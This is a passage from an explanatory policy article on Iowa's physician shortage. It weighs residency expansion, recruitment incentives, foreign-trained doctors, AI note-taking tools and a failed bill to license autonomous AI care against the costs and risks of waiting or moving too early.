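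Iowa's largest investment is in training. Physicians often settle where they complete their residency, the years of supervised practice after medical school. In February 2025 the governor proposed using federal money to create 115 residency positions (Office of the Governor of Iowa, *Gov. Reynolds introduces bill to improve rural healthcare access*, 2025). Federal officials approved the expansion on June 5, 2026, and Iowa HHS (2026) expects about $49.5 million a year to support at least 128 more physicians in training.

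Lynch said new residency programs need at least five years after federal approval to produce graduates, so the first would finish around 2031. If residencies last three or four years, 128 positions would produce 32 to 43 new physicians a year. Nationally, 47 percent of physicians practice in the state where they finished training (AAMC's *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026)). At that rate, Iowa would keep 15 to 20 of each year's graduates. A medical school planned in Dubuque would take even longer to help, since students who start in 2028 would not finish a residency before about 2035.

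Paying clinicians to move works faster. An $8 million state program offers bonuses or loan repayment to those who commit to working in high-need counties for up to five years full time (Business Record's *State opens applications for $8 million health care workforce incentive program* (2026)). According to Iowa HHS, the state also received $209 million for the first year of a federal rural health program and could get about $1 billion over five years. Business Record (2026) reports that the first grants put nearly $66 million into equipment and $12.6 million into recruiting. These incentives can fill a rural vacancy within months, but they don't increase the number of doctors in Iowa if the new doctor comes from Des Moines.

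Iowa has less to gain from expanding what nurse practitioners may do, because they can already diagnose and prescribe without a supervising physician. Doctors trained abroad already make up about a quarter of US physicians. Making it easier to license them could help sooner than new residencies, because many have years of experience.

AI can also relieve the shortage without treating anyone. Lynch uses a program that listens to appointments and writes the notes, and calls it "a huge time saver". UnityPoint planned to give similar tools to all its clinicians by early 2026. If each of the 1,580 family physicians used the time saved for one more visit a day, Iowa would gain about 360,000 visits a year, though tired physicians might prefer to go home earlier. That gain is within the estimate above of 220,000 to 550,000 visits freed by AI treatment, and note-writing tools need no new license.

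### The cost of waiting

The Cicero Institute is right that delay can hurt people. A patient whose blood pressure stays high for a year because no clinic has an opening faces a greater risk of stroke. Although HSB 766 failed, clinics can already use AI short of L3 to interview such patients and draft prescriptions for a clinician to approve.

If clinics did this widely, checking the AI's decisions would keep 14 to 36 Iowa physicians from other work each year without L3. Clinics may not do it widely, because insurers often don't pay for such services and a small clinic may not have the money to set one up. The bill's payment rules might therefore have helped more patients than its L3 license, and legislators could pass those rules separately.

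Starting too early can also harm patients. At 520,000 to 1.3 million visits a year, an AI that made one more serious mistake per 10,000 visits than clinicians do would add about 50 to 130 serious mistakes annually. Supervised use across the state could reveal a difference that small while already providing care to patients.
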